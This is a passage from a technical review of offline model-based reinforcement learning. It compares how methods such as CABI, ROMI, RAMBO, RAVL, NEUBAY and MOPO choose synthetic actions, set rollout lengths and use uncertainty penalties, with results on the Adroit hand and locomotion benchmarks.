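|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four expert sets, summed | 362.7 | 418.3 | 425.9 | 431.2 | 467.7 |
| Pen, human | 68.9 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 75.1 |
| Pen, cloned | 44.0 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 54.7 |
| The other six, summed | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
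| Total | 476.7 | 520.6 | 526.5 | 529.2 | 607.0 |

When a model of the recorded behaviour chooses the synthetic actions, adding the forward model raises the total score by 44 points. MOPO also uses forward models trained on this data, but it lets the policy in training choose the actions, and its total is 6.4. This contrast supports the claim that the policy's choice of actions causes much of the poor performance.

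The comparison between CABI and MOPO is weaker evidence about the choice of synthetic actions than the scores suggest, because the two methods also use different learners. CABI's BCQ keeps its actor near the actions in its training data, unlike MOPO's SAC. That restraint could explain much of the difference between the two methods, since adding a cloning term to the actor was enough to make the model-free EDAC work on pen-human. The methods also mix real and synthetic data differently. Small differences from the copied BCQ scores in the first column may reflect the implementation.

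On pen-human, adding forward-model data lowers the score by 11 points (standard deviation 9.3), and adding data from both models lowers it by 19 (standard deviation only 1.4). These synthetic actions imitate the demonstrator, so the actor can't be the cause. The most likely cause is that a model trained on 5,000 transitions makes poor predictions even close to them. The agreement check more than recovers the loss. It also does better than using less synthetic data. On the four datasets where Lyu and colleagues tried keeping a random 20% of the synthetic data, the scores sum to 258.9, compared with 315.5 for the check and 266.5 for BCQ alone. The overall gain from the forward model comes entirely from the expert data, and relocate-expert accounts for 31 of the 44 points.

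Lyu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoders with a random policy and kept the agreement check.

| Dataset | BCQ alone | CABI | CABI with random actions | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, cloned | 44.0 | 54.7 | 37.6 | -2.1 |
| Pen, expert | 114.9 | 127.6 | 106.3 | -0.6 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hammer, expert | 107.2 | 128.9 | 103.8 | 0.3 |

Random actions made BCQ slightly worse on all four datasets, and Lyu and colleagues concluded that the autoencoders are critical. But BCQ's summed score fell by only 7%. Random commands to 24 or 26 joints lie far from anything a demonstrator did, yet they caused nothing like MOPO's collapse, so unfamiliar synthetic actions are evidently not enough to cause one. Random actions aren't optimised towards the model's favourable errors as an actor's are, the check discards the 80% of transitions on which the models disagree most,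 and BCQ constrains its own actor. The ablation doesn't show how much each of these helped to prevent a collapse.

A cleaner experiment would keep the learner fixed and vary only the source of the actions. It would train BCQ, or another restrained learner, once on rollouts by its own actor and once on rollouts by the behaviour model, with the same share of real data. If the run on its own actor's rollouts also beat BCQ trained on the recordings alone, the restraint on the learner would matter more than the choice of actions. Running MOPO with demonstrator-like rollouts would not be enough, because SAC's actor would still drift towards unrecorded actions. The synthetic data would no longer include those actions, so the critic's values for them would go uncorrected, as they do when SAC trains on the recordings alone.

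### Running the model backwards

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already removed the actor from data generation and reversed the direction of the rollouts. Its method, ROMI, trains a reverse model $\hat{p}(s, r \mid s', a)$, which predicts the previous state and the reward. Starting from a recorded state, ROMI uses an autoencoder to sample an action that could have led there, predicts the previous state, and repeats. Each synthetic path, read forwards, therefore ends at a recorded state.

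Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of reverse rollouts with a U-shaped maze whose recordings never include a collision with a wall. A forward model trained on these recordings has no data showing that walls block movement, so a greedy rollout can go straight through one towards the goal, and the critic then assigns high values to an impossible shortcut. A reverse rollout starts from a recorded state and adds new paths to it. The reverse model can still make errors, such as placing the previous state on the far side of a wall, but the path doesn't lead out into unrecorded states with inflated values. The argument assumes that reverse models are about as accurate as forward ones, and measurements by Wang and colleagues on their own tasks support this.

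With BCQ or CQL as the learner, ROMI was the best or comparable to the best method on 16 of 24 D4RL datasets, which covered mazes and locomotion but not the hand. Lyu and colleagues compared rollout directions on the Adroit hand tasks, where backward rollouts scored a total of 526.5 and forward rollouts 520.6. When an imitation of the demonstrator chooses the actions, forward rollouts are unlikely to drift toward overrated states, and the direction hardly matters.

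Contact may also make reverse prediction harder on the hand, because many starting positions can end in the same grip, so the earlier state is hard to infer from the later one. Even so, ROMI does far better than MOPO on pen-human in the results that Ni and colleagues collect. This is further evidence that combining demonstrator-like actions with a restrained learner helps, though again the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

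### Starting from a cloned policy

A milder change still lets the policy in training choose the synthetic actions but initializes it with behaviour cloning. The first rollouts then stay near the data, where the model is most accurate. Rigter and colleagues compared this with a random initial policy on the twelve locomotion datasets. The total score was 826.2 with the cloned start and 812.4 with the random one, with standard deviations of 34 and 48 respectively, so the cloned start made no clear difference.

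This fits the loop described above, because behavior cloning sets only the actor's starting policy, and later updates still follow the critic. Pre-trained model-free learners on Adroit also often lost a good initial policy soon after ordinary reinforcement learning began. The locomotion test is weak evidence about narrow data, however, because Rigter and colleagues ran it with another safeguard already in place.

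### Models trained against the actor

That safeguard is an adversarial dynamics model. In RAMBO, the method of Rigter and colleagues, the actor chooses the synthetic actions as usual, but the model keeps changing so that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. Its training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda V^{\pi} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{T}(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

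The first term of the model's training objective, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.0003, lowers the current policy's value $V^\pi$ in the model by making outcomes less likely if they are better than the critic's estimate and more likely if they are worse. The second term rewards accurate predictions on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. This accuracy term dominates on recorded transitions but has no direct influence at unrecorded actions, where the predictions become pessimistic. Training runs for 2,000 iterations, each with 1,000 updates of the actor and critic followed by 1,000 updates of the model.

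This reverses the bias in step 4 of the loop, because the model now changes to lower the estimated value of any action the actor prefers without support from the data. In the one-dimensional example, with $\lambda$ raised to 0.03, RAMBO's actor settled near 0.3, the best recorded action, after the same 15 iterations.

On the locomotion datasets, turning off RAMBO's adversarial updates lowered its total score from 826.2 to 694.4. But on four of the twelve datasets, none of them medium-expert, RAMBO did best with $\lambda = 0$, when the actor was free to exploit an ordinary model. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, at least with large datasets and few action dimensions. RAMBO was weakest relative to other methods on the medium-expert data, where it totalled 245 over the three robots, compared with 307 for CQL.

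Rigter and colleagues used random actions in the rollouts for five of six datasets in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, because random actions worked better than the actor's own. Like the CABI result, this suggests that an actor can be a worse source of synthetic actions than random sampling.

Online methods also often adapt the model to the policy, usually to raise the policy's return. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is risky offline because, without real experience, changes that raise imagined returns can move the model away from the true dynamics, which strengthens the loop. They cite earlier comparisons in which methods that adapt the model this way did worse than methods that keep it fixed.

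Their own method, ROMBRL, is adversarial like RAMBO but updates the actor differently. RAMBO treats the model as fixed during each actor update, while ROMBRL accounts for how the model will respond to the update and how the limit on the model's departure from the data will adjust. On one Walker2d dataset, alternating updates that treated the model as fixed gave the lowest return. Accounting for only the model's response raised the return slightly, and accounting for the limit's adjustment as well raised it a great deal.

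Over nine locomotion datasets, ROMBRL averages 92.8, compared with 82.7 for RAMBO and 95.9 for MOBILE, which keeps its models fixed. Chen, Xu and colleagues then added random noise to the real dynamics at test time, with a standard deviation of 5% of each state change. ROMBRL scored 93.4, while MOBILE fell to 85.3 and RAMBO to 66.0. EDAC, which has no dynamics model, fell the most, from 93.0 to 68.3, so model-free training can also produce fragile policies. All of these averages use three seeds.

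The theoretical guarantee for such methods is weaker than it first appeared. Chen, Xu and colleagues report that two lemmas behind one of Uehara and Sun's algorithms are wrong. They prove a replacement bound with the same concentrability coefficient, but its error shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows. The bound also requires a set of candidate models wide enough to contain the true dynamics. For Gaussian models, the width they derive grows with the square of the state dimension. The derivation also assumes many recordings of every state-action pair, but demonstrations with continuous states and actions almost never repeat a pair exactly.

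*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) adds an adaptive weighting to robust model training. On the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper, removing the weighting increased prediction error across a range of rollout lengths and lowered the scores. Medium-replay datasets are among the more varied locomotion datasets, so this result is weak evidence about narrow demonstrations.

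The experiments with RAMBO and ROMBRL don't include Adroit either. A test on pen-expert would be informative, because a policy optimised against the worst plausible model should in theory match the demonstrator when there is enough data. If RAMBO scored far below behaviour cloning there, either its adversarial updates did not make the model pessimistic enough at unrecorded actions, or the problem lay outside the model's predictions.

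## Short rollouts and values that are never corrected

A policy trained on synthetic rollouts can fail even when every prediction is right. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and kept the rest of the usual procedure, and scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine locomotion datasets. They trace the failure to the points where rollouts stop. This cause doesn't require model error, so it is an alternative to both reasons Lyu and colleagues gave for the Adroit scores.

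### How a value escapes correction

Synthetic rollouts start at recorded states and stop after $k$ steps. An edge-of-reach state is one that some policy can reach at step $k$ but no policy can reach sooner. It therefore appears in the training data only as a next state $s'$, never as a state $s$ from which the actor tries an action. The Bellman update uses the value at $s'$ to compute a target for the value at $s$, so the critic's estimate for an edge-of-reach state affects other values but is never corrected itself.

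Suppose an agent moves along positions numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at each step can go left, stay or go right. Staying at position 0 gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the best policy has a value of 100 at position 0. The dataset contains only positions 0 and 1, rollouts last two steps, and the model is exact. The critic's initial value at position 3 happens to be 150.

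| Position | Steps at which a rollout can be there | Does training update its value? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | Yes | 100 | 145.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | Yes | 99.0 | 147.0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Yes | 98.0 | 148.5 |
| 3 | 2 only | No | 97.0 | 150 |

The learned values rise to the right, so the actor moves right, away from the only reward. More rollouts of the same length don't help, because none of them takes an action from position 3. Three-step rollouts would correct the value of position 3 but not that of position 4.

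In this table the error stays at 150. With a neural network it can grow, because changing the network's output for one state also changes its output for similar states. Suppose raising the value at position 2 by 1 raises the value at position 3 by $c$. The next target for position 2 then rises by $0.99c$, and if $c$ is above about 1.01, each round of updates adds more than the last. When Sims and colleagues ran the standard loop without a penalty on Walker2d's medium-expert data, the critic's values passed $10^{10}$.

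Model exploitation can't explain values of that size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, such values would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the actor's rewards in the learned model averaged 3.96, the same as in the true simulator. On two other datasets, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

### Replacing the model with the simulator

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all measure the dynamics model's uncertainty and penalise it. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties vanish and all three methods reduce to the same loop, which let Sims and colleagues test them together. The table compares that loop with RAVL, the remedy they propose, using six seeds per entry.

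| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
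| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

HalfCheetah mostly survives the change, and Hopper and Walker2d mostly don't. (The two identical HalfCheetah entries of 72.2 also have identical standard deviations, which may be a copying slip.)

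The swap removes the model's errors and the penalty together. But the unpenalised loop also failed with the learned model on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where the model's rewards were accurate, so the penalty must have been doing something other than compensating for bad predictions. Sims and colleagues argue that it kept the actor away from edge-of-reach states by accident, since uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where rollouts also tend to end. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, which supports only a partial overlap.

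They also moved gradually from the learned model to the simulator by blending the two sets of predictions. MOPO failed as the model got better, even though they retuned its penalty weight over the range 1 to 200.

Unpenalised loops don't always collapse, however. RAMBO lost only part of its locomotion score when Rigter and colleagues turned off its adversarial updates. They used a learned model and a cloned starting policy, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the severity of the problem evidently depends on settings as well as rollout length.

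### Correcting 0.4% of the states

The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from a toy task with exact dynamics. A point moves in the plane according to $s' = s + a$. Rollouts start anywhere in a square from -2 to 2 on each axis and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved for the first 25 epochs. The policy then began to aim at places where the critic's values were untested, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of reward.

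Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with correct values supplied only at edge-of-reach states. The correction applied to 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned the task. At least in two dimensions, wrong values at a small fraction of states were enough to cause the failure.

Correct values aren't available in practice, so RAVL looks for the suspect states by training several critics. Critics that start from different random weights tend to agree where training has updated them and disagree elsewhere. RAVL uses the lowest estimate as the target:

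$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

RAVL also includes a term from the model-free method EDAC that keeps the critics different from one another. Ten critics were enough on every locomotion dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 30. On the toy task, the critics' estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than at others, and RAVL did about as well as the version that used the correct values.

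Taking the minimum over the critics constrains the actor more without a dynamics model than with one. EDAC trains its critics only on recorded actions, so they disagree about any action the demonstrator didn't take, and the minimum pushes the actor back towards the data. RAVL also trains its critics on the actor's own actions in synthetic rollouts. These critics disagree mainly about the states where rollouts end, so the actor is freer to depart from recorded behaviour.

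With learned models and no estimate of model uncertainty, RAVL averages 77.3 over twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO. The best rollout length was one step for six of the nine datasets in the table above, so longer rollouts don't explain RAVL's success.

### What a longer rollout does to the error

A longer rollout can also weaken the untested value, through discounting. Ni and colleagues extend a result of Sims and colleagues to show by how much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the critic's value at the state where a rollout of $H$ steps stops. Update the values backwards from there, and let $\delta_j$ be the error that the $j$-th update leaves because the critic doesn't fit its target exactly. The total error $\xi_j$ after $j$ updates satisfies

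$$\xi_j \leq \delta_j + \gamma\, \xi_{j-1}, \qquad \xi_0 = \varepsilon$$

and unrolling this to the first state of the rollout gives

$$\xi_H \leq \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_{H-j} + \gamma^H \varepsilon$$

The sum is the total contribution of the errors in the updates, and the last term is what remains of the error at the cut-off. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 50 at the cut-off and an error of 0.1 in every update.

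| Rollout length | $\gamma^H$ | Contribution of the cut-off | Contribution of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| 500 steps | 0.007 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

Rollouts are usually kept to 1 to 5 steps to limit compounding error, which leaves the critic almost entirely dependent on the value at the cut-off. A rollout of 500 steps would remove nearly all of that dependence.

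The bound measures error against the policy's value in the dynamics model, so a 500-step rollout through a bad model can satisfy it and still be useless. It also covers only the first state of a rollout, and a state one step before the cut-off keeps 99% of the error at the cut-off. Longer rollouts reduce the average error at later states because a smaller share of transitions lies near a cut-off.

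One response to this trade-off is to use a model that predicts several steps at once. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues) proposes such a model. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses one, and cites the edge-of-reach result as a reason to roll out complete episodes.

In its published form, MOReL instead moves a rollout that enters an uncertain region to a halting state with a large penalty, so the critic has a defined value there and does not need to extrapolate. Ni and colleagues say this is why MOReL could use horizons of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding error.

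### NEUBAY

NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, relies on long rollouts instead of pessimism. Most offline methods prepare for the worst model that fits the data. NEUBAY maximises the average return over plausible models:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}}\left[J(\pi, m)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is a probability distribution over models given the dataset. Training works as follows:

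1. Train the ensemble of 100 networks, selected by validation error as described earlier, and treat them as 100 equally likely versions of the environment.
2. Draw a recorded trajectory up to a random time step, and draw one model. Unlike MBPO, keep that model for the whole rollout.
3. Let the actor choose actions from the full history of states, actions and rewards, including the recorded part. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, provides this memory to the actor, and a separate one provides it to the critic.
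4. Continue until the standard deviation of the models' predictions exceeds its largest value on any recorded state and action, the task's termination rule applies, or the episode reaches its time limit. Only the termination rule sets the future value to zero. After the other two, the critic's estimate stands in for the remaining rewards.
5. Train the actor and critic on the joined trajectories, with a weight that sets the balance between the recorded and synthetic parts.

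The synthetic rewards carry no uncertainty penalty.

The actor has a memory because it doesn't know which of the 100 models it is in and has to find out from what happens. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset covers only one of them, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble's disagreement about the other is about ten times as large. With a strong uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. Without one, the agent tries the other machine briefly and stays with it if it pays better. The agent loses a little reward in the trial when the unfamiliar machine is worse.

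Memory could also help on the pen task in a simpler way, by letting a policy infer the missing finger velocities from successive joint angles. Without memory, NEUBAY's score on pen-cloned fell from 91.3 to 75.6, but the score with memory had a standard deviation of 21.2. On pen-human, the version without memory scored higher, 28.0 against 20.8.

On locomotion tasks with 1,000-step episodes, NEUBAY's rollouts were far longer than the usual 1 to 20 steps. In most of these tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts often ran for the whole episode. Layer normalisation keeps the predictions from diverging over rollouts this long.

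### Cutting the rollouts earlier

Ni and colleagues tested the effect of rollout length by ending rollouts at a lower level of disagreement. The strictest threshold, the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, produced rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps.

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Pen, human | Pen, cloned | Hammer, cloned | Average of the three | Average of 12 locomotion datasets |
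|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the maximum on the data | 20.8 | 91.3 | 14.4 | 42.2 | 80.1 |
| the 99.9th percentile | 27.2 | 15.7 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 69.6 |
| the 99th percentile | 16.8 | 10.6 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 45.1 |
| the 90th percentile | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 22.5 |

Most of the fall from 42.2 to 1.9 on Adroit comes from pen-cloned, which accounts for 91 of the 121 points lost across the three datasets. Scores on the other two collapse only at the strictest setting. They are highest at middle settings, but by margins within the variation between seeds.

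The pen-cloned score also dropped 76 points when the threshold moved from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile. The maximum depends on the single most uncertain transition in the dataset, so the good result relies on a threshold that one transition can change.

In the runs that collapsed, the critic's values on the recorded data were much higher than the policy's performance justified, as expected if the value estimates at the rollout cut-off were never tested. Results with fixed horizons on locomotion tasks also support this explanation.

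| Dataset | 3 steps | 10 steps | 256 steps | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 71.2 | 98.7 | 108.0 | 109.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.7 | 3.2 | 115.8 | 114.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 2.4 | 4.5 | 60.2 | 106.4 |

Short rollouts work on HalfCheetah but not on the other two tasks, as with the true simulator. The two groups used different models, learners and code, so their agreement is good evidence that the cut-off causes the failure on locomotion tasks.

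The type of critic matters less. NEUBAY normally trains ten critics and takes the lower of two drawn at random as its target, which mildly limits overestimation. Replacing these with standard SAC critics lowered the locomotion average from 80.1 to 70.3, and also using the 90th-percentile threshold lowered it to 23.6.

Shrinking the ensemble lowered the Adroit average moderately, to 30.0 with 20 models and 32.6 with 5. NEUBAY leaves out the pessimistic uncertainty penalty. Adding one with a weight of 1 raised the score on pen-human, a small, narrow dataset, from 20.8 to 35.9, but lowered the score on pen-cloned from 91.3 to 77.2.

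### Why demonstrations should make it worse

Rollouts start only from recorded states, so a dataset with few of them should leave more of the reachable states at the edge, where rollouts end. A one-step rollout is the extreme case. On pen-human, it trains the critic only at the 5,000 recorded states. Whenever the actor departs from the demonstrator, the predicted next state is probably one whose value has never been corrected. Relying on these uncorrected values could help explain why MOPO scored low on the hand even with such short rollouts.

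High dimension makes the edge larger. Suppose that a state can move up to one unit per step in any of $n$ directions, and that all rollouts start from the same point. After $k$ steps they can reach a ball of radius $k$, and everything outside radius $k-1$ is edge-of-reach. The share of the ball's volume in that outer shell is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

For five-step rollouts, the outer shell that only the last step can reach holds 49% of the ball's volume in 3 dimensions, the number of action dimensions in Hopper, and 99.5% in 24, the number in the pen task. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because a hand can't move freely in 24 directions and a policy visits only a small part of the ball. Rollouts from a million varied starting states would also cover much of one another's outer shells, which rollouts from 25 similar demonstrations can't do.

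Long rollouts help less on the hand than on the walking robots because the hand's episodes are short. A pen episode lasts at most 100 steps and a hammer episode 200, so even a rollout over the whole episode leaves 37% of the cut-off error on pen and 13% on hammer. NEUBAY's gains on pen-cloned show that this reduction can be enough when the dataset is large and varied. On pen-human, NEUBAY did badly at every rollout length. Model error is a likely reason, because the model was fitted to only 5,000 transitions and longer rollouts rely on it more.

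Sims and colleagues found some support for the link with narrow data in image-based control tasks. RAVL scored higher than a standard method based on the DreamerV2 agent on all four medium and medium-expert datasets, by 5 points on average, but about 1 point lower on average on the more varied random and medium-replay datasets. They had expected this, because narrower data should leave more edge-of-reach states. However, the standard deviations reach 34 points, and RAVL still used an uncertainty penalty in these experiments.

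They also say that the dynamics models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, which is why edge-of-reach states are the main problem there, and that other tasks may combine this problem with model error. The model is probably much less accurate on Adroit.

The success of some methods on the hand doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible. A term that ties the actor to recorded actions, as in MoMo, keeps the actor where the model is accurate, but it also keeps predicted next states near recorded ones, where the critic has been trained. EDAC, whose critics RAVL borrows, has inconsistent results on pen-human, scoring 52.1 in its original paper, according to Ni and colleagues, but 9.2 in the pre-training experiments described earlier.

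Running the Adroit tasks with the true dynamics would settle much of this, but neither Sims and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues report such a test. It would take four runs on pen-human, testing ordinary critics and RAVL's minimum in both a learned model and the true simulator. If ordinary critics succeeded in the simulator, model error would be the main cause of MOPO's failure. If they failed there but the minimum succeeded, edge-of-reach states would be enough to cause the failure on their own. If the minimum worked in the simulator but not in the learned model, both causes would be present. The missing finger velocities are again an obstacle, though they could be estimated from successive joint angles.

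## Uncertainty penalties and their limits on narrow data

Yu and colleagues designed MOPO to keep an actor from exploiting an inaccurate model, yet it scored near zero on the robot hand. Like most related methods, MOPO relies on an estimate of where the model is wrong. On narrow data, this estimate can miss errors that the actor then exploits. It can also mark nearly everything outside the demonstrations as dangerous, so the actor can do little except imitate them.

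### Four forms of pessimism

MOPO subtracts a penalty from every synthetic reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a) \rVert_F$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each ensemble member predicts a spread around its own prediction, and the uncertainty $u$ is the largest of these spreads. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single iteration of MBPO, in which the model trains once and SAC then learns from the penalised rollouts. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses the penalty, pairing it with PPO, which limits the size of each policy update.

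Yu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this scheme. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return, $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ its penalised return in the model, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the discounted sum of $u$ along its rollouts in the model. Suppose that $\lambda u$ is always large enough to cover the effect of the model's error on the return. The unpenalised model return then differs from the true one by at most $\lambda \epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again:

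$$J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\leq\; \tilde{J}(\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi)$$

The trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest penalised return, so for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \geq \tilde{J}(\hat{\pi}) \geq \tilde{J}(\pi) \geq J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

If the demonstrator encounters little uncertainty, the trained policy should do almost as well as the demonstrator. MOPO's score of -0.6 on pen-expert therefore means some part of the argument fails in practice. Either SAC didn't find the policy with the highest penalised return, or $\lambda u$ didn't cover the model's errors. The second possibility is serious because $u$ is only the network's own estimate of noise. The Adroit simulator is deterministic, so this estimate mostly reflects how closely the network fits the recorded transitions. A large network can fit 5,000 transitions very closely and then predict a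 small spread for actions that aren't in the data.

MOReL measures how far apart the ensemble members' predictions are, and it applies a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty:

$$s' = \text{HALT} \quad \text{if} \quad \max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i(s,a) - \mu_j(s,a) \rVert_2 > \text{threshold}$$

The halting state is absorbing, so a rollout can't leave it. It gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step, so its value is $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, or $-100\kappa$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Below the threshold there is no penalty. This is the method as the paper describes it, but Lu and colleagues found that the published code computes the threshold differently and has an undocumented minimum trajectory length of four steps. They couldn't tell whether MOReL beat MOPO on locomotion because of its form of pessimism or in spite of it.

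COMBO doesn't estimate uncertainty. It adds a term to the critic's training that lowers values on synthetic state-action pairs and raises them on recorded ones:

$$\min_Q \; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{rollouts}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

The last term is the ordinary Bellman error on a mixture of real and synthetic data, with target $y$. A badly calibrated ensemble can't distort COMBO's penalty, but the penalty lowers the value of an accurate synthetic transition as much as that of a wrong one.

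MOBILE penalises disagreement about value instead of disagreement about the next state. Each model $i$ predicts a next state, the critic evaluates it, and the standard deviation of the results lowers the target:

$$y = \hat{r} + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - \beta\, \mathrm{Std}_i\Big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{p}_i,\, a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\Big)$$

MOBILE's measure suits tasks that involve contact. Suppose two models disagree by a millimetre about a fingertip's position, and the pen stays in the hand if one is right but falls if the other is. MOReL's measure registers little more than a millimetre. MOBILE's registers the loss of all the later bonuses, but only if the critic has already learned that holding the pen is valuable. If the critic gives both outcomes the same value, there is no penalty.

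### When the models agree and are wrong

An ensemble's members disagree because they start from different weights and see different samples, and these differences don't necessarily reflect the size of the error. In the earlier scalar example, an ensemble of linear models can be trained on the noise-free demonstrations from random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent corrects only the combination of weights that the data determine and leaves the rest unchanged. At the unrecorded action $a = -s$, the trained models' predictions have a standard deviation of $0.056s$, but their average is wrong by $0.47s$. Weight decay, which MOPO's code applies to its models, would shrink the disagreement further without correcting the error.

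Lu and colleagues measured how well different penalties track the model's true error on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They tested each model with the two procedures described earlier, using datasets from other policies and replayed rollouts from policies that exploited the model. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and squared error, where 1 means the penalty ranks the transitions in the same order as the error. Each figure averages over all datasets for that robot, with 12 seeds.

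| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
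| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | -0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The third penalty combines the members' predicted spreads with the differences between their predictions and is the best or equal best in every column. On HalfCheetah, the three useful penalties lose about 0.2 when the data come from exploiting policies. On Hopper they lose almost nothing, so only one of the two robots provides evidence that exploitation makes the penalty miss errors.

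These figures are probably optimistic for a penalty in actual use. Lu and colleagues trained the exploiting policies without a penalty, so training did not favor errors that the penalty misses. Training an actor against the penalty favors those errors, because its objective increases most when the model overestimates the reward and the penalty is low.

The penalties were also tested on how well they detect the largest errors. For the worst 1% of transitions, the ensemble's standard deviation ranked a transition with a large error above an ordinary one 93% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.25, so on average about three in four of the transitions it flagged were not among the worst 1%. The penalties were worse at detecting transitions far from the data. At the 10% level, average precision was 0.55 for large errors and 0.38 for distant transitions.

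Lu and colleagues saw an advantage in a penalty that stays low far from the data, because the model can be right there and the actor can then learn from those transitions. But they also connected the low penalty with a known fault of neural networks, which can map very different inputs to similar internal features. When a model is trained on a million varied transitions from a walking robot, low disagreement far from the data may well mean that it generalises, but there is much less reason to believe this with 25 demonstrations.

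Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*, tested whether MOPO's uncertainty estimate rises when data are removed. They chose 1,000 transitions from Walker2d's medium-replay set and found the 49,952 transitions in their neighbourhood. They removed these neighbours in steps of 10%, retraining the models and measuring the uncertainty at the chosen points each time. MOPO's estimate barely changed. This is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, because about 250,000 transitions remained and the test didn't measure the true error at the chosen points. If the models still predicted well there, the uncertainty should have stayed low.

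Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test on Adroit. They generated synthetic transitions with demonstrator-like actions and compared ways of choosing which to keep before training BCQ. One method kept the 20% with the lowest ensemble variance.

| Synthetic data added to BCQ | Pen, cloned | Pen, expert | Hammer, cloned | Hammer, expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 114.9 | 0.4 | 107.2 | 266.5 |
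| All of it | 43.4 | 121.8 | 3.1 | 126.8 | 295.1 |
| A random 20% | 41.2 | 112.6 | 0.9 | 104.2 | 258.9 |
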